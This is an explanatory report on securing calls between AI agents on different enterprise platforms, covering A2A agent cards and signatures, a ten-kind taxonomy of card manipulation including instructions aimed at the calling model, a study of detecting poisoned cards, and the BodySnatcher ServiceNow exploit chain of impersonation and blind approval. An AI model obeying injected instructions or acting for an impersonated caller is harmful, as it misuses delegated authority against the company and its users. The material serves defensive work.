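# Securing calls between AI agents on different enterprise platforms: caller identity, delegated permissions and monitoring

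## What happens when an agent on one platform calls an agent on another

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools or other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions and has no such loop, an agent that can open a support ticket or change an order does more than produce text, so its errors end up in a company's records.

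Companies often build their agents on a vendor's platform, such as ServiceNow, Microsoft Copilot Studio or Salesforce. The platform also stores each agent's permissions and logs its actions. A large company may well use all three of these platforms, with its support tickets on one and its customer files on another.

On each platform, an authority issues identities to people and programs, and the systems that accept those identities form a trust domain. Within a trust domain, the receiving side can readily identify the caller because both sides rely on the same directory. When a call comes from another trust domain, the receiving side needs another way to check the caller's claims. OAuth is the usual standard for letting one application act for a user in another without the user handing over a password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation,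 describes OAuth as working well for agents inside one trust domain while the user waits for the result. It may fall short when a call crosses domains or the work continues after the user has left.

A trust domain and a company need not have the same boundaries. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the governance their agents share: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A company with agents on three vendors' platforms fits this scheme awkwardly. It configures every agent and can switch any of them off, but the identity checks between them depend largely on what the vendors have built.

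### Three platforms and four identities

One example will serve throughout. Dana, a buyer at an equipment supplier, wants to know whether a customer's warranty covers a replacement pump. She asks a purchasing agent on platform A. The purchasing agent has no access to fault reports, so it asks a ticketing agent on platform B. The ticketing agent finds the fault report, but the warranty terms are in the customer's file on platform C, so it asks a customer-records agent there. Dana has dealt only with the purchasing agent and may not know the others exist.

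When the request arrives at platform C, four different identities could count as the caller's:

- the human user, Dana, who wanted the answer;
- the agent, meaning the ticketing agent as somebody configured it, with a name and an owner;
- the software instance, one running copy of that agent on one server, which may last only minutes;
- the platform, here B, which vouches for the agents it hosts.

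The four identities need to be distinguished because a problem with each calls for a different response. If Dana changes jobs, her access should end while the agent continues to serve her colleagues. If an intruder takes over one running copy of the agent, administrators would want to stop only that copy. If someone steals the key that platform B uses to sign its statements about callers, every agent on B becomes suspect. A record that holds only one of the four identities cannot support all of these responses.

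South notes that agents commonly act in a way that the receiving service cannot tell apart from the user acting in person, and recommends that an agent instead prove that it acts on the user's behalf while remaining identifiable as itself. Some agents also alternate between acting on their own and acting for a user. The ticketing agent might tidy up old tickets overnight on its own and work for Dana in the morning, and the same permissions may not suit both jobs.

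Authentication establishes only who is calling, so the receiving service also needs authorization to determine what that caller may do. According to South, the service must decide whether this agent may perform this action, for this person, at this time. Platform C can be certain that the ticketing agent is calling and still have no good reason to release the warranty file, because Dana has no right to see it.

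### A2A, MCP and vendors' own connections

Two open protocols cover different parts of this traffic. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects an agent to tools and data. An MCP server offers read-only material, such as files, and functions that the model can call, such as a database search. Jaiswal (2026) recounts in *MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP's designers had in mind a single AI application talking to a process on the same computer. South adds that the initial design had no authentication, which was added after discussion among MCP's users.

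The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) reduces the protocol to four objects: a card that describes an agent, a message, a task with an identifier and a state, and an artifact, which is the task's output. A2A treats the called agent as opaque, so the caller cannot see its model, memory, tools or plan. In the example, the requests from A to B and from B to C could travel over A2A, while the ticketing agent searches its own ticket database over MCP.

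A vendor can also link agents through proprietary connections, with its own format for identities and permissions. A shared login system can simplify calls between agents within that vendor's products, but calls to agents outside them are harder. South warns that proprietary identity systems for agents would force developers to build one-off integrations and leave companies with several security models, each with its own weaknesses. Vendors can support a shared protocol alongside their own connections. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that Microsoft has built A2A into Copilot Studio, and lists Salesforce and ServiceNow among the protocol's supporters. The figure of 150, published by the protocol's host at the time, counts supporters and does not measure how many calls cross from one vendor to another.

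Google announced A2A in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. The Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation and also oversees MCP, now oversees A2A. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) announced the move in August 2026, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reported the project's formal acceptance ten days later.

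The current version is slightly less certain. The foundation dates version 1.0, the first stable specification, to March 2026. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press article from November, lists 1.0.1 as the stable version and 1.1 as a release candidate. Products lag behind the specification. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) show that this integration software moved from version 0.3.0 to 1.0.0 only in August 2026, so two agents that both support A2A may still need a compatibility setting before they can exchange a message.

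### The six steps of a call

The purchasing agent begins with discovery. It starts with a need stated in words, such as finding the fault report for a pump, and obtains a network address and a list of acceptable ways to log in. Under A2A, both come from the agent card, which the ticketing agent publishes at a fixed web path. Platform A can also take the card from a private catalogue, or an administrator can enter the details by hand. The calling side decides which agent to call, and it matters whether an administrator or the language model makes that choice. An administrator may have drawn up a list of permitted agents. Without one, the choice can fall to the model, because a card describes skills by names, tags and example requests. Ghumare's second part of *A2A v1.0* (2026) notes that matching a task to such descriptions takes either a model or a routing table that the developer supplies.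 Cryptographic signatures can only partly establish that the card is genuine.

Platform B then authenticates the caller. The caller presents a credential of a type listed on the card. Rijo gives the options as an API key (a long secret string), standard web authentication, OAuth, OpenID Connect (which adds user login to OAuth) and mutual TLS (in which both machines present certificates). Platform B checks the credential and either refuses the call or attaches a caller identity to it.

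These credentials establish different things. If every agent on platform A shares one API key, the key identifies only the platform, not any agent or user on it. A certificate might identify a single running copy of the purchasing agent without identifying Dana. South treats authenticating the agent and authenticating the user as separate problems, and adds that the user's intent to delegate also needs to be captured. A call can pass the check on the agent even if the user was never authenticated.

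If platform A reports Dana's identity, platform B still has to work out which of its own accounts, if any, is hers. This is called account linking. B matches an outside identity, such as a work email address, to one of its accounts, with all the permissions attached to that account. None of A2A's four objects is a user account, so platform B and the administrators who configure it decide the matching rule. If both platforms use the company's single sign-on service for logins, they can match Dana through a record they already share. Otherwise, B may match on something weaker, and a loose rule can give a caller a real employee's permissions based on an unverified email address. B may also map every call from platform A to one general-purpose account. This is simple to run, but Dana's own permissions then don't affect the call.

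The purchasing agent delegates the task by sending platform B a message that states the work, along with whatever proof of authority it has. Platform B can answer immediately, reject the request, or open a task and return its identifier. Its decision depends on what Dana asked for and consented to, how the purchasing agent's model reworded her request, and how much of her authority platform B's rules allow to transfer with it.

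By the time the customer-records agent receives its task, two models have paraphrased Dana's request. South observes that a click on a button is a clear and auditable grant of intent, whereas an agent has to infer what the user has authorised from loose instructions, sometimes from a scanned document or a voice recording. South also lists chains of delegation among the open problems, because they lack a clear mechanism for reducing the permitted actions at each link.

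In A2A, an agent that lacks the authority to continue can put the task into a state that signals a need for authorization and explain what is missing. If the customer-records agent did this, the ticketing agent could put its own task into the same state, and so on back to the purchasing agent, which could ask Dana. Ghumare describes two safeguards. First, the missing credential should be sent through a separate channel that the requesting agent controls, because every agent in the chain could read a credential passed along it. Second, an agent must not treat the change of state as permission, or assume that a credential obtained for one interruption covers later messages on the same task.

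The caller can't see how the task is carried out. It sends the task and receives status updates and, if all goes well, an artifact. The ticketing agent's model selects which tools to use, and platform B's access controls allow or block each use. The tools may have their own permissions that exceed Dana's. A tool may also need to log in to the application behind it. In October 2025 South noted that MCP had not fully standardised how a tool server authenticates to that application, and that developers often relied on custom code.

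When the ticketing agent finds that the warranty terms are elsewhere, it calls an agent on platform C, and the same steps repeat between B and C. Platform C has no direct exchange with platform A, so it receives information about Dana only through B. If B forwards only its own agent's identity, C has no basis for applying Dana's permissions, even if its administrators want to.

South points out that a long task can outlast its original access token, so somebody must renew the credential without adding permissions. The purchasing agent also needs a way to learn the result. It can wait, check at intervals, keep a connection open, or register a web address to which platform B will send updates. Because the caller chooses that address, Ghumare reports, the specification tells agents to refuse addresses in private network ranges. Otherwise an outsider could use the update mechanism to send requests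 inside somebody else's network. Knowing a task's identifier should not be enough to access the task. Ghumare advises checking the caller's rights on every read and giving the same reply whether a task is missing or off limits, so that nobody can discover tasks by guessing.

Each platform keeps its own log of these events, and the vendor and the customer's administrators decide what to keep. Ghumare names observability as a gap that developers complain about, since one request can pass through an agent, a gateway and several tool servers, each with separate instrumentation. A2A helps to some extent. Its tasks have identifiers, a context identifier groups related tasks, and the project's software can emit traces in OpenTelemetry, an open format for following a request across systems. But the task that A opened on B is separate from the one that B opened on C. Unless the platforms pass along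 a common identifier, only platform B can show that the two are related, and an investigator who starts from C's log has to go through B to trace the request back to Dana.

### Borrowed authority

A call can go through all six steps correctly and still do harm. The basic fault is older than language models. On a shared computer, for example, a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) might be allowed to write to a protected directory that holds both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user who has no right to touch those records runs the compiler and names the billing file as its output file, and the compiler overwrites it. This takes no stolen password, because the user is allowed to run the compiler and the compiler is allowed to write to the directory. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate authority that is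 induced to use that authority for someone who lacks it.

The ticketing agent could easily become one. It can request customer files from platform C because its work requires them. The customer who typed the fault report has no such access, except perhaps to their own file, but their words will be part of the input to the agent's model.

A programmer can fix the compiler by making it check the user's own rights before it opens a file that the user has named. This works because the file name has a fixed place in the command, and the compiler treats whatever the user types there as a file name. A language model does not separate instructions from data as firmly. Dana's request, the purchasing agent's paraphrase of it and the customer's fault report can all reach the ticketing agent's model as text, and the model may take any of it as an instruction. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits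 this weakness by writing text so that a model will follow it instead of, or as well as, its proper task.

The survey *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) separates attacks through the user's own input from indirect attacks, which hide instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent reads while working. Calls between agents add another route, because the message that states the task can also carry the attacker's instructions. An attacker who alters a task's description or limits at one point in the chain can cause every later agent to carry out the altered version. The survey cites an experiment by Lee and Tiwari (2024) in which messages between language models passed injected instructions from agent to agent. The survey's claims about agents in different organisations are largely inferred from work of this kind. The inference is plausible,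 because an agent that acts on another agent's output has no obvious reason to treat it with more suspicion when it comes from a different company.

The natural countermeasure is to mark which parts of a message are instructions and which are content. Deng and colleagues recommend enforcing this separation at the boundary between agents, and caution that a single hop without it can let hidden instructions back into the chain. A2A messages label their parts as text, files or structured data, but these labels identify only the format, and one text part can contain both Dana's question and a stranger's sentence.

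An attacker who steers one agent may be able to use its access to reach other systems, which is called lateral movement. In an office network, an intruder might steal a password on one machine and use it to log in to a file server. Between agents, the company has already built the connection and supplied the credentials. If the text of a fault report makes the ticketing agent request another customer's file from platform C, the request correctly passes authentication because the caller is the ticketing agent.

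## How agents find each other, and what a signed agent card proves

An agent card is a short file in JSON, a text format for structured data. When the purchasing agent needs a fault report, the ticketing agent's card may be the only information it has about that agent. The card gives the address where Dana's task will be sent, and its descriptions can determine whether the ticketing agent gets the task. An attacker who controls the card can therefore divert the task before anyone has logged in.

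### The fourteen fields

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines 14 fields for an agent card and requires eight of them: the agent's name, description, version number, network addresses, supported protocol features (such as streaming), input formats, output formats, and skills. The other six are optional: the provider's name and website, a link to documentation, an icon, the available login methods, the rules on which login methods a caller must use, and signatures.

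Several of these fields hold ordinary prose. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) identifies the name, description, provider and skills as text that a calling model reads. Most of this text is in the skills. The specification calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept", and nothing in the card binds the description to the tools behind it. The ticketing agent's card could describe a skill as searching fault reports when that skill can also close tickets.

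The address field is defined just as loosely. In production it must hold a full HTTPS address, but its definition does not require that address to be on the domain that served the card. A company may have good reason to host its website and its agents on different domains, but without that requirement, someone can also copy a genuine card, change the address and receive tasks meant for the original agent.

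The specification requires a server to authenticate every request against the requirements it has declared. The fields for declaring them are optional, so a server that leaves them out has no requirements to enforce. A publisher can also offer a brief public card and list some skills only on an extended card for callers who have logged in.

### Signing a card and checking the signature

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The publisher signs with a key it keeps private, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

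The signature covers an exact sequence of characters, but two programs can write the same JSON content differently, for example by changing the field order or spacing. The publisher therefore first puts the card into a standard form. It removes the signatures field, since a signature cannot cover itself, and leaves out optional fields that nobody set. It then applies the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard that sorts fields by name, writes numbers in a uniform way and removes unnecessary spaces.

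Next, the publisher writes a header that names the signing algorithm and the key, and can also give a web address for the public key. The publisher signs the header and the card together and adds the result to the card's signatures field. A card can have several signatures, so a publisher can move to a new key while some callers still rely on the old one.

The caller takes the signature from the card, obtains the public key and converts the card to the same standard form. It then checks the signature against the converted card. If anyone without the private key has changed even one letter of a description, the check fails.

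The specification is slightly inconsistent about the standard form. Its detailed rules require keeping an optional field that the publisher has deliberately set to its default value, such as a streaming flag set to "off", but its short checklists for signing and verifying require removing fields with default values. If the publisher's software follows the detailed rules and the caller's follows the checklist, a genuine card with such a field will fail the signature check. This failure is safe, but a team that sees it often may be tempted to switch the check off.

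Signature checking is not automatic. The specification recommends, but does not require, that callers verify at least one signature before they trust a card. *Card Signing*, in the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes signing and verifying as separate options, so a publisher can sign cards that no caller checks. Ghumare reports that A2A's Python and JavaScript libraries already contain the necessary functions, and ranks verification by the caller above every other security measure.

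### Why the caller should trust the key

An attacker could create a key pair, write a card that claims to belong to platform B's ticketing agent, sign it with the private key, and put the public key's address in the header. A caller that fetches the key from that address will find the signature valid. The signature stops other people from changing the address, but that doesn't help when the attacker chose it.

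So the caller needs a reason from outside the card to trust the key. The specification allows the caller to keep a store of trusted keys. Administrators might record platform B's public key when they set up the connection, and have the purchasing agent reject any card for B's agents whose signature doesn't verify with that key. Alternatively, the caller can fetch keys over the web, but only from approved addresses, such as B's own domain. This is easier to maintain, but someone who takes over B's web server could replace both the card and the published key.

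*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, lists what an operator must decide: which issuers to accept, where to get their keys, which algorithms to allow, and what to do when a publisher withdraws a key or a card. The last is easy to neglect. The specification forbids the use of expired or revoked keys, but the header fields it lists include no expiry date for the card itself. An old card could therefore keep passing signature checks for as long as its key remains valid, even if the publisher has given up the address on it.

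An attacker who cannot forge the signature on an agent card can remove it instead. Because signatures are optional, a caller that accepts unsigned cards would accept this one too. To prevent this, the caller has to record which publishers sign their cards and refuse any unsigned card from them.

### What a valid signature leaves open

If the caller has good reason to trust the key, a valid signature shows that the holder of that key published the card and that nobody has altered it since. This is particularly useful when the card comes from a catalogue or a stored copy, because the HTTPS connection then identifies only the intermediary. According to AG2, tampering could send calls to another host, remove a login requirement, or advertise capabilities the agent lacks. The signature exposes all three changes unless whoever made them has the key.

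A signature on an agent card cannot show that what the publisher wrote is true. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card can still contain exaggerated claims about what an agent does, or instructions meant for the calling model. Ghumare likewise separates checking the signature from deciding whether to give an organisation work.

The signature also does not identify the software that will answer the call. Linux Foundation describes signed cards as a feature for "cryptographic identity verification", which is accurate only if the identity meant is that of the card's publisher. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) notes that nothing inherently ties a card's contents to the running program. For agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, Red Hat's remedy is to give every running agent a cryptographic identity and verify it before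 trusting the agent's card. Red Hat's follow-up, *Who really built that?* (2026), treats whether a trustworthy party built the card as a further problem. A card also does not prove to the receiving platform who is calling at the time of a request.

### Ten ways to manipulate a card

Security researchers identified forged cards as a threat soon after A2A appeared. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who publishes a false card on a malicious domain to hijack tasks, extract data or impersonate another agent. Ghumare distinguishes shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, from context poisoning, in which the card's descriptions and sample requests contain instructions for the model that reads them. Requiring a signature from a known key stops shadowing, because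 the attacker does not have the key, but it does not stop a publisher who poisons a card and then signs it.

It is less clear how often such attacks succeed. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) cites a success rate of up to 70% for forged identities in peer-to-peer discovery. This figure comes from other work and is an upper bound, so it is weak evidence of the risk to an A2A caller that checks signatures.

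Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort the manipulations into ten kinds, in three groups according to the attacker's aim:

| Aim | Manipulation | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Influence which agent the caller selects | Indirect injection | Writes explicit instructions to the calling model |
| | Ranking manipulation | Uses superlatives, unsupported figures or comparisons with rivals |
| | Evaluator manipulation | Addresses the security checker and asks for a clean result |
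| Misrepresent what the agent does | Skill deception | Advertises skills that differ from the agent's real behaviour |
| | Skill chaining | Describes skills that look harmless singly but do harm together |
| | Out-of-context skills | Adds skills foreign to the agent's purpose, such as payments on a weather agent |
| Avoid detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with look-alike or invisible characters |
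| | Context pollution | Buries instructions in a mass of harmless text |
| | URL pivot | Sends the caller to a deceptive or redirected address |
| | Metadata gaps | Leaves fields missing or contradictory to hinder checks |

Some of these are hard to tell from ordinary business writing, because vendors praise their products and careless administrators leave fields blank. A checker has to decide when praise becomes an attempt to steer the calling model, and sensible people could disagree about that.

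### The cards on the public internet

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested an agent card from each of 36.1 million registered domains in the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They collected 310 distinct valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains.

That count covers only the public part of A2A. It leaves out cards behind a login or in a company's private catalogue, and the search probably missed agents on subdomains as well. The cards of the three agents that serve Dana would most likely be missing. Badly formed cards can also cause undercounting. In a separate survey, API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations that publish a card, but a client that follows the standard could read the cards of only ten.

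Two people then labelled each of the 310 cards independently. They agreed on 300 and settled the other ten, all borderline cases between benign and suspicious, by discussion. In total, they labelled 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency agent, and its marketing copy included a request that models recommend it first, which is closer to aggressive advertising than to theft. The labels reflect only the text of each card, since nobody tested how the agents behaved. A dishonest agent with a modest description would have counted as benign.

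The survey found that openly manipulative text was rare in public cards. The paper doesn't report how many cards were signed or declared a login method, so it doesn't show how many of their publishers use the protections that A2A offers.

### Checking the text before the calling model reads it

Because a signature does not verify a card's claims, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a validator, SECCARD, that examines the card's text before the calling agent uses it. SECCARD first checks that the card has all the required fields. It then applies fixed rules to look for signs of manipulation, such as commands, superlatives, private network addresses, disguised characters and skills that do not fit the agent's description. Each sign adds to a score. A card that scores 3 to 7 is classed as suspicious, and one that scores 8 or more is classed as malicious. This stage uses no language model, so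 instructions in a card cannot override the rules.

After that, a language model reads the card and classifies it as benign, suspicious or malicious. This model is separate from the calling agent and has no tools or memory, so an injection that fools it can only make it return the wrong label. It reads at most the first 6 KB of the card, and more than 95% of the public cards fit within that limit. An attacker could put instructions beyond that point, although the fixed rules flag unusually long descriptions.

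The researchers tested nine models in this role. The published results cover only the models' classifications, without the fixed rules, and come from the public cards and two sets of altered or invented ones.

For the first set, the researchers picked 60 benign public cards at random and made ten altered copies of each, one for each kind of manipulation. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%). It wrongly flagged 5.0% of all 282 benign public cards, which is a better guide to what a company should expect. Other models showed a much wider gap between the two rates. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, wrongly flagged 5.0% of the 60 originals but 25.9% of the 282, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance if the 60 were a random sample.

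For the second set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 260 manipulative cards from scratch, presenting them as coming from healthcare, legal, financial and translation services. The manipulation ranged from overt to subtle. The nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the cards. This set had no benign cards, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

The gap between 97.0% and 25.8% is due far more to the choice of model than to the choice of test. GPT-5.5 scored highest on both sets, with 97.0% and 92.3%. Mistral Nemo, a small model that anyone can download, scored lowest on both, with 33.7% and 25.8%.

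The invented cards were still somewhat harder, and eight of the nine models did worse on them. One likely reason is that they were deliberately varied in subtlety. The mix of attacks also differs, with 60 examples of every kind in the first set but 35 of some kinds and 15 of others in the invented set. GPT-5.5's score fell from 100% to 86% for ranking manipulation and from 97% to 67% for metadata gaps, though the latter drop reflects only five misses on 15 cards.

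The choice is harder for a company that wants to run the check on its own machines. The three downloadable models in the test, all small enough for a single modest graphics card, caught between 25.8% and 63.5% of the invented cards. Speed is less of an obstacle, because the slowest model took about 17 seconds per card and a caller needs to repeat the check only when a card changes.

These tests measure whether a model recognises a manipulative card, not whether the card would fool a calling agent. The attackers also did not adapt their text after seeing which cards failed, as a determined attacker would. Two other projects come closer to testing the calling agent. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, *Agent Card Poisoning* (Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar, 2026) showed in a controlled setting that manipulated cards can redirect calling agents to an attacker's address. A2ASecBench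 (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether A2A systems withstand six classes of attack, two of which work through the card, by forging it or by disguising what the agent can do. The redirection result matters most for the purchasing agent, because it shows that a poisoned card can send a caller to the wrong address, at least in the laboratory.

### Open discovery, registries and allowlists

The company partly controls how much depends on the card's text, because it chooses whether its agents get cards from the fixed web path, a catalogue or an administrator, who can store a complete card in advance.

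With the fixed path, the caller needs to know only the agent's domain. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* recommends this method for agents that are open to the public, or within an organisation that controls the domain. The fixed path is also the easiest route for an attacker, who can register a domain cheaply and publish a card there without breaking into anything. If the purchasing agent may call any agent it finds, its safety depends entirely on its own checks.

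A registry, or curated catalogue, puts somebody in charge of deciding which agents are listed. *Agent discovery naming and resolution the missing pieces to A2A*, a vendor's article, proposes that registries confirm an agent's skills, scan its card for prompt injection and issue a signature on approval. Actual checks may be narrower. According to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*, Google's Agent Registry validates a card's form against the A2A specification before listing it. The registry accepts cards of up to 10 KB, more than SECCARD's model would read, and makes the skills searchable by keyword, so a publisher who writes the skill descriptions has some influence over which searches return the agent.

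A registry can also prevent a caller from checking the signature. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed card with only five fields: name, description, addresses, version and skills. An application that receives only those fields has to trust whoever trimmed the card. It cannot check the publisher's signature because the signature and some of the fields it covered have been removed.

Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry. Each vendor may maintain its own, which creates another difficulty for companies that use several vendors. An Internet-Draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, lists four proposals for finding agents through the domain name system alone, so agreement on a common method may take some time.

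For Dana's company, a fixed allowlist is probably the better choice, because its administrators already know which agents should talk to one another. If they allow the purchasing agent to call only the ticketing agent and a few others, its model never sees cards from unapproved agents. The model may still read the approved cards to choose among them, however, and an exaggerated description on one card could lead it to send that agent tasks meant for another.

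The list also depends on the approved providers staying honest and secure. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider a takeover of a legitimate provider's domain more serious than a malicious newcomer, because the attacker benefits from any earlier vetting. If the list records only the domain, the purchasing agent fetches and accepts the attacker's new card. If it records the signing key, and the provider stores the private key away from the web server, the new card fails the signature check unless the attacker has also stolen the key. If the administrators have stored the whole card, the purchasing agent never reads the replacement, but somebody has to approve a fresh copy whenever the provider makes a genuine change.

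Even a stored card does not help if the attacker takes over the ticketing agent itself. The card's signature is still valid and its address is still correct, so the purchasing agent sends Dana's request to the attacker.

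## How a receiving platform decides who is calling

The agent card contains no information about the caller, so platform B has to rely on what arrives with Dana's request, usually a credential and a name. The credential can show which software is calling, but the name is only a claim about a person, and B needs a separate reason to accept it.

Some agents do not check who is calling. Microsoft (2026) lists weak authentication among the faults that attackers exploit in companies' AI workflows. Microsoft also warns that if an agent requires no login, anyone with the link can use its capabilities. When an agent does require a credential, the protection depends heavily on the type of credential.

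### What each credential proves

| Credential | What it proves about the caller | What follows if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared secret | It has a string that several callers hold | Anyone can pose as any of those callers, and a replacement has to reach all of them |
| API key | It has the string that the platform gave to one application | Anyone can pose as that application until an administrator cancels the key |
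| Client certificate (mutual TLS) | It controls the private key that matches a certificate from a trusted authority | The certificate alone is harmless, but a thief with the private key can pose as that client until the certificate expires or the platform rejects it |
| OAuth client token | It has a token that an authorization server recently issued to one application | A thief has that application's access, within the token's limits, until the token expires |
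| Signed user assertion | It has a statement in which a trusted signer vouches for a named user | A thief can pose as that user until the statement expires; a thief with the signing key can pose as any user |

An API key is technically also a shared secret, since both the caller and the platform know it, but it differs in how many callers hold the same string. If each application has its own key, an administrator can cancel one without disrupting the others, and the log can at least show which application called.

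Both kinds of string travel with every request, so an attacker can copy them from a log that records them or from a compromised server. A private key never leaves its owner. The caller uses it to sign part of the exchange as the connection opens, and the platform checks the signature against the certificate. Anyone who records the traffic gets nothing they can reuse. However, many companies end the encrypted connection at a gateway, so the application behind it sees only the gateway's report of which certificate the caller used.

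To get an OAuth client token, the application proves its identity to an authorization server. The token typically lasts minutes or hours, so a stolen one soon stops working, but a thief who steals the credential used to request tokens can keep requesting new ones. A client token represents only the application, though OAuth can also issue tokens that represent a user who has logged in and consented.

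Of the credentials in the table, only the signed user assertion identifies Dana. This short statement typically gives her identity, the signer, the intended recipient and an expiry time, and B has to check all four. If B didn't check the recipient, for example, it would accept an assertion meant for platform C. Even a valid assertion doesn't show whether Dana asked for this particular task or which agent is presenting the assertion.

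### Why a valid integration can name the wrong person

Aaron Costello, head of security research at the security company AppOmni, told TechInformed that Slack and Microsoft Teams use a secret to authenticate to ServiceNow "on behalf of a user". The secret authenticates the integration, which is the software that connects the outside service to ServiceNow, and the integration then names the user.

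This arrangement can be reasonable if the integration has logged the user in and nobody else holds its credential. Slack can identify which of its users typed a message, and ServiceNow relies on Slack to report that correctly. But an attacker who obtains the credential can name any user the integration is allowed to name. A client certificate makes the credential harder to steal, but an attacker who gets the private key can do the same. The platform could limit the damage by allowing each integration to name only certain users, and never an administrator.

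The receiving platform then links the named user to one of its own accounts to determine what the call is permitted to do. A work email address is a weak basis for this match because Dana's colleagues, customers and suppliers all know hers, and a company may give a departed employee's address to a successor. Linking the fixed user numbers on both platforms is more reliable, provided Dana has shown once that she controls both accounts.

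### BodySnatcher as four design decisions

Costello found a ServiceNow flaw in which both conditions failed. It is publicly listed as CVE-2025-12420, and AppOmni, which sells security products for ServiceNow, named it BodySnatcher. An attacker with no account could become an administrator of a customer's instance (the customer's own copy of the platform). The only thing the attacker needed to know about the victim was an email address. AppOmni published the full attack chain, which depends on four design decisions.

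ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows fixed workflows, called topics, that developers write for tasks such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Employees can reach it from Slack or Teams through the Virtual Agent API. For each integration, ServiceNow keeps a provider record that specifies how the integration authenticates and how ServiceNow matches an outside user to an account. Misidentifying a caller had limited consequences because the chatbot could do only what its topics allowed.

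ServiceNow later released Now Assist AI Agents, which adds agents driven by language models. It came with new providers intended for agents on other platforms that call over A2A. These providers authenticated callers with a fixed secret, and **ServiceNow shipped the same secret to every customer**. Costello assumes ServiceNow did this to make the experience smoother for users. A caller presenting the secret could be any customer's integration or an outsider who had learned it. On its own, the secret gave no special privileges, because the chatbot still treated the caller as unauthenticated.

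The new providers linked accounts by email address alone, so if a caller supplied an existing user's address, the platform handled the rest of the conversation as that user's. ServiceNow's software lets a provider require multi-factor authentication, such as a code from the user's phone, but these providers did not require it. The company's own single sign-on and multi-factor checks made no difference, because the attacker never went through the normal login.

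Costello considers the risk from these two decisions alone fairly small. An attacker could message the human support desk under a colleague's name and ask for a favour, but would not receive the replies, which went to a preset address the attacker did not control.

The danger grew because **callers could reach the code that runs ServiceNow's agents by two routes, and only one required them to log in with an existing account**. That route was the A2A interface. After login, it converted each request into the chatbot's format and placed it in the chatbot's queue, where an internal topic started the agent. A caller could also start the same topic through the Virtual Agent API, which did not have that login requirement.

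An agent could run outside testing if it was active and the calling user had the necessary permissions. An attacker who named an administrator had those permissions. According to Costello, people generally understood that administrators first had to deploy the agent to a channel with the AI feature switched on. Costello could not see all of the code and inferred some of the internal steps, but his working demonstration confirms that the route works.

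Finally, **a default agent could create records in any table**. ServiceNow supplied this agent as an example with its AI application. ServiceNow stores user accounts and their roles as records in tables, so the agent could create an administrator account. It also had the same identifier on every instance, so an attacker did not have to look for it. Because the attacker could impersonate an administrator and use this unusually broad tool, there was no useful limit on what they could do.

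In the demonstration, Costello impersonated an administrator and had the agent create a user and give that user the administrator role. He then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

The flaw's entry in MITRE's catalogue (2026) classifies it as "execution with unnecessary privileges". That describes the default agent well but leaves out the failure to authenticate the user. A company that only reduced its agents' privileges would still have let strangers act under its employees' names.

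### Why human confirmation did not stop the attack

ServiceNow had set the tool that created records to a supervised mode, in which the agent stops and asks for approval before it acts. During the demonstration, the agent asked twice, once before creating the user and once before assigning the role.

Costello never saw either question, because the agent's replies went to the address set in advance. He waited several seconds, then sent a second message under the same false identity, telling the agent to go ahead. The platform accepted this as the administrator's approval. He approved the role the same way.

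The supervised mode addresses a different risk. Its approval request gives a real administrator a chance to notice if the model plans something other than what they asked for. In this attack, the model had understood the task correctly, but the identity of the person who gave it was in doubt. The approval could not confirm that identity because it came through the same channel and depended on the same unverified email address.

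The approval also didn't depend on anyone having read the question. If the agent had included a random code in the question and required it in the answer, Costello's blind approval would have failed, but an attacker who could read the replies would have copied the code.

A company's single sign-on might not have stopped the final login. AppOmni argues that an attacker could have told the agent to permit direct logins, or to create an interface that needs no login and can change any record. The published demonstration included neither step, but the attacker already had administrator powers that would allow both.

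### Dates, severity and reported exploitation

AppOmni reported the flaw to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that the October update reached most of the instances ServiceNow hosts. Partners and customers who run the software themselves received patches to install. The public entry followed on 12 January 2026. According to The Stack, ServiceNow told Costello that it had delayed the entry to give those customers time to patch.

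The entry rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 on version 4.0 of CVSS, the usual scale for software vulnerabilities. The score reflects an attack that works over a network and needs neither an account nor a mistake by the victim. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-12420* lists 9.8 under version 3 of the scale, so the different scores do not indicate a disagreement about the flaw.

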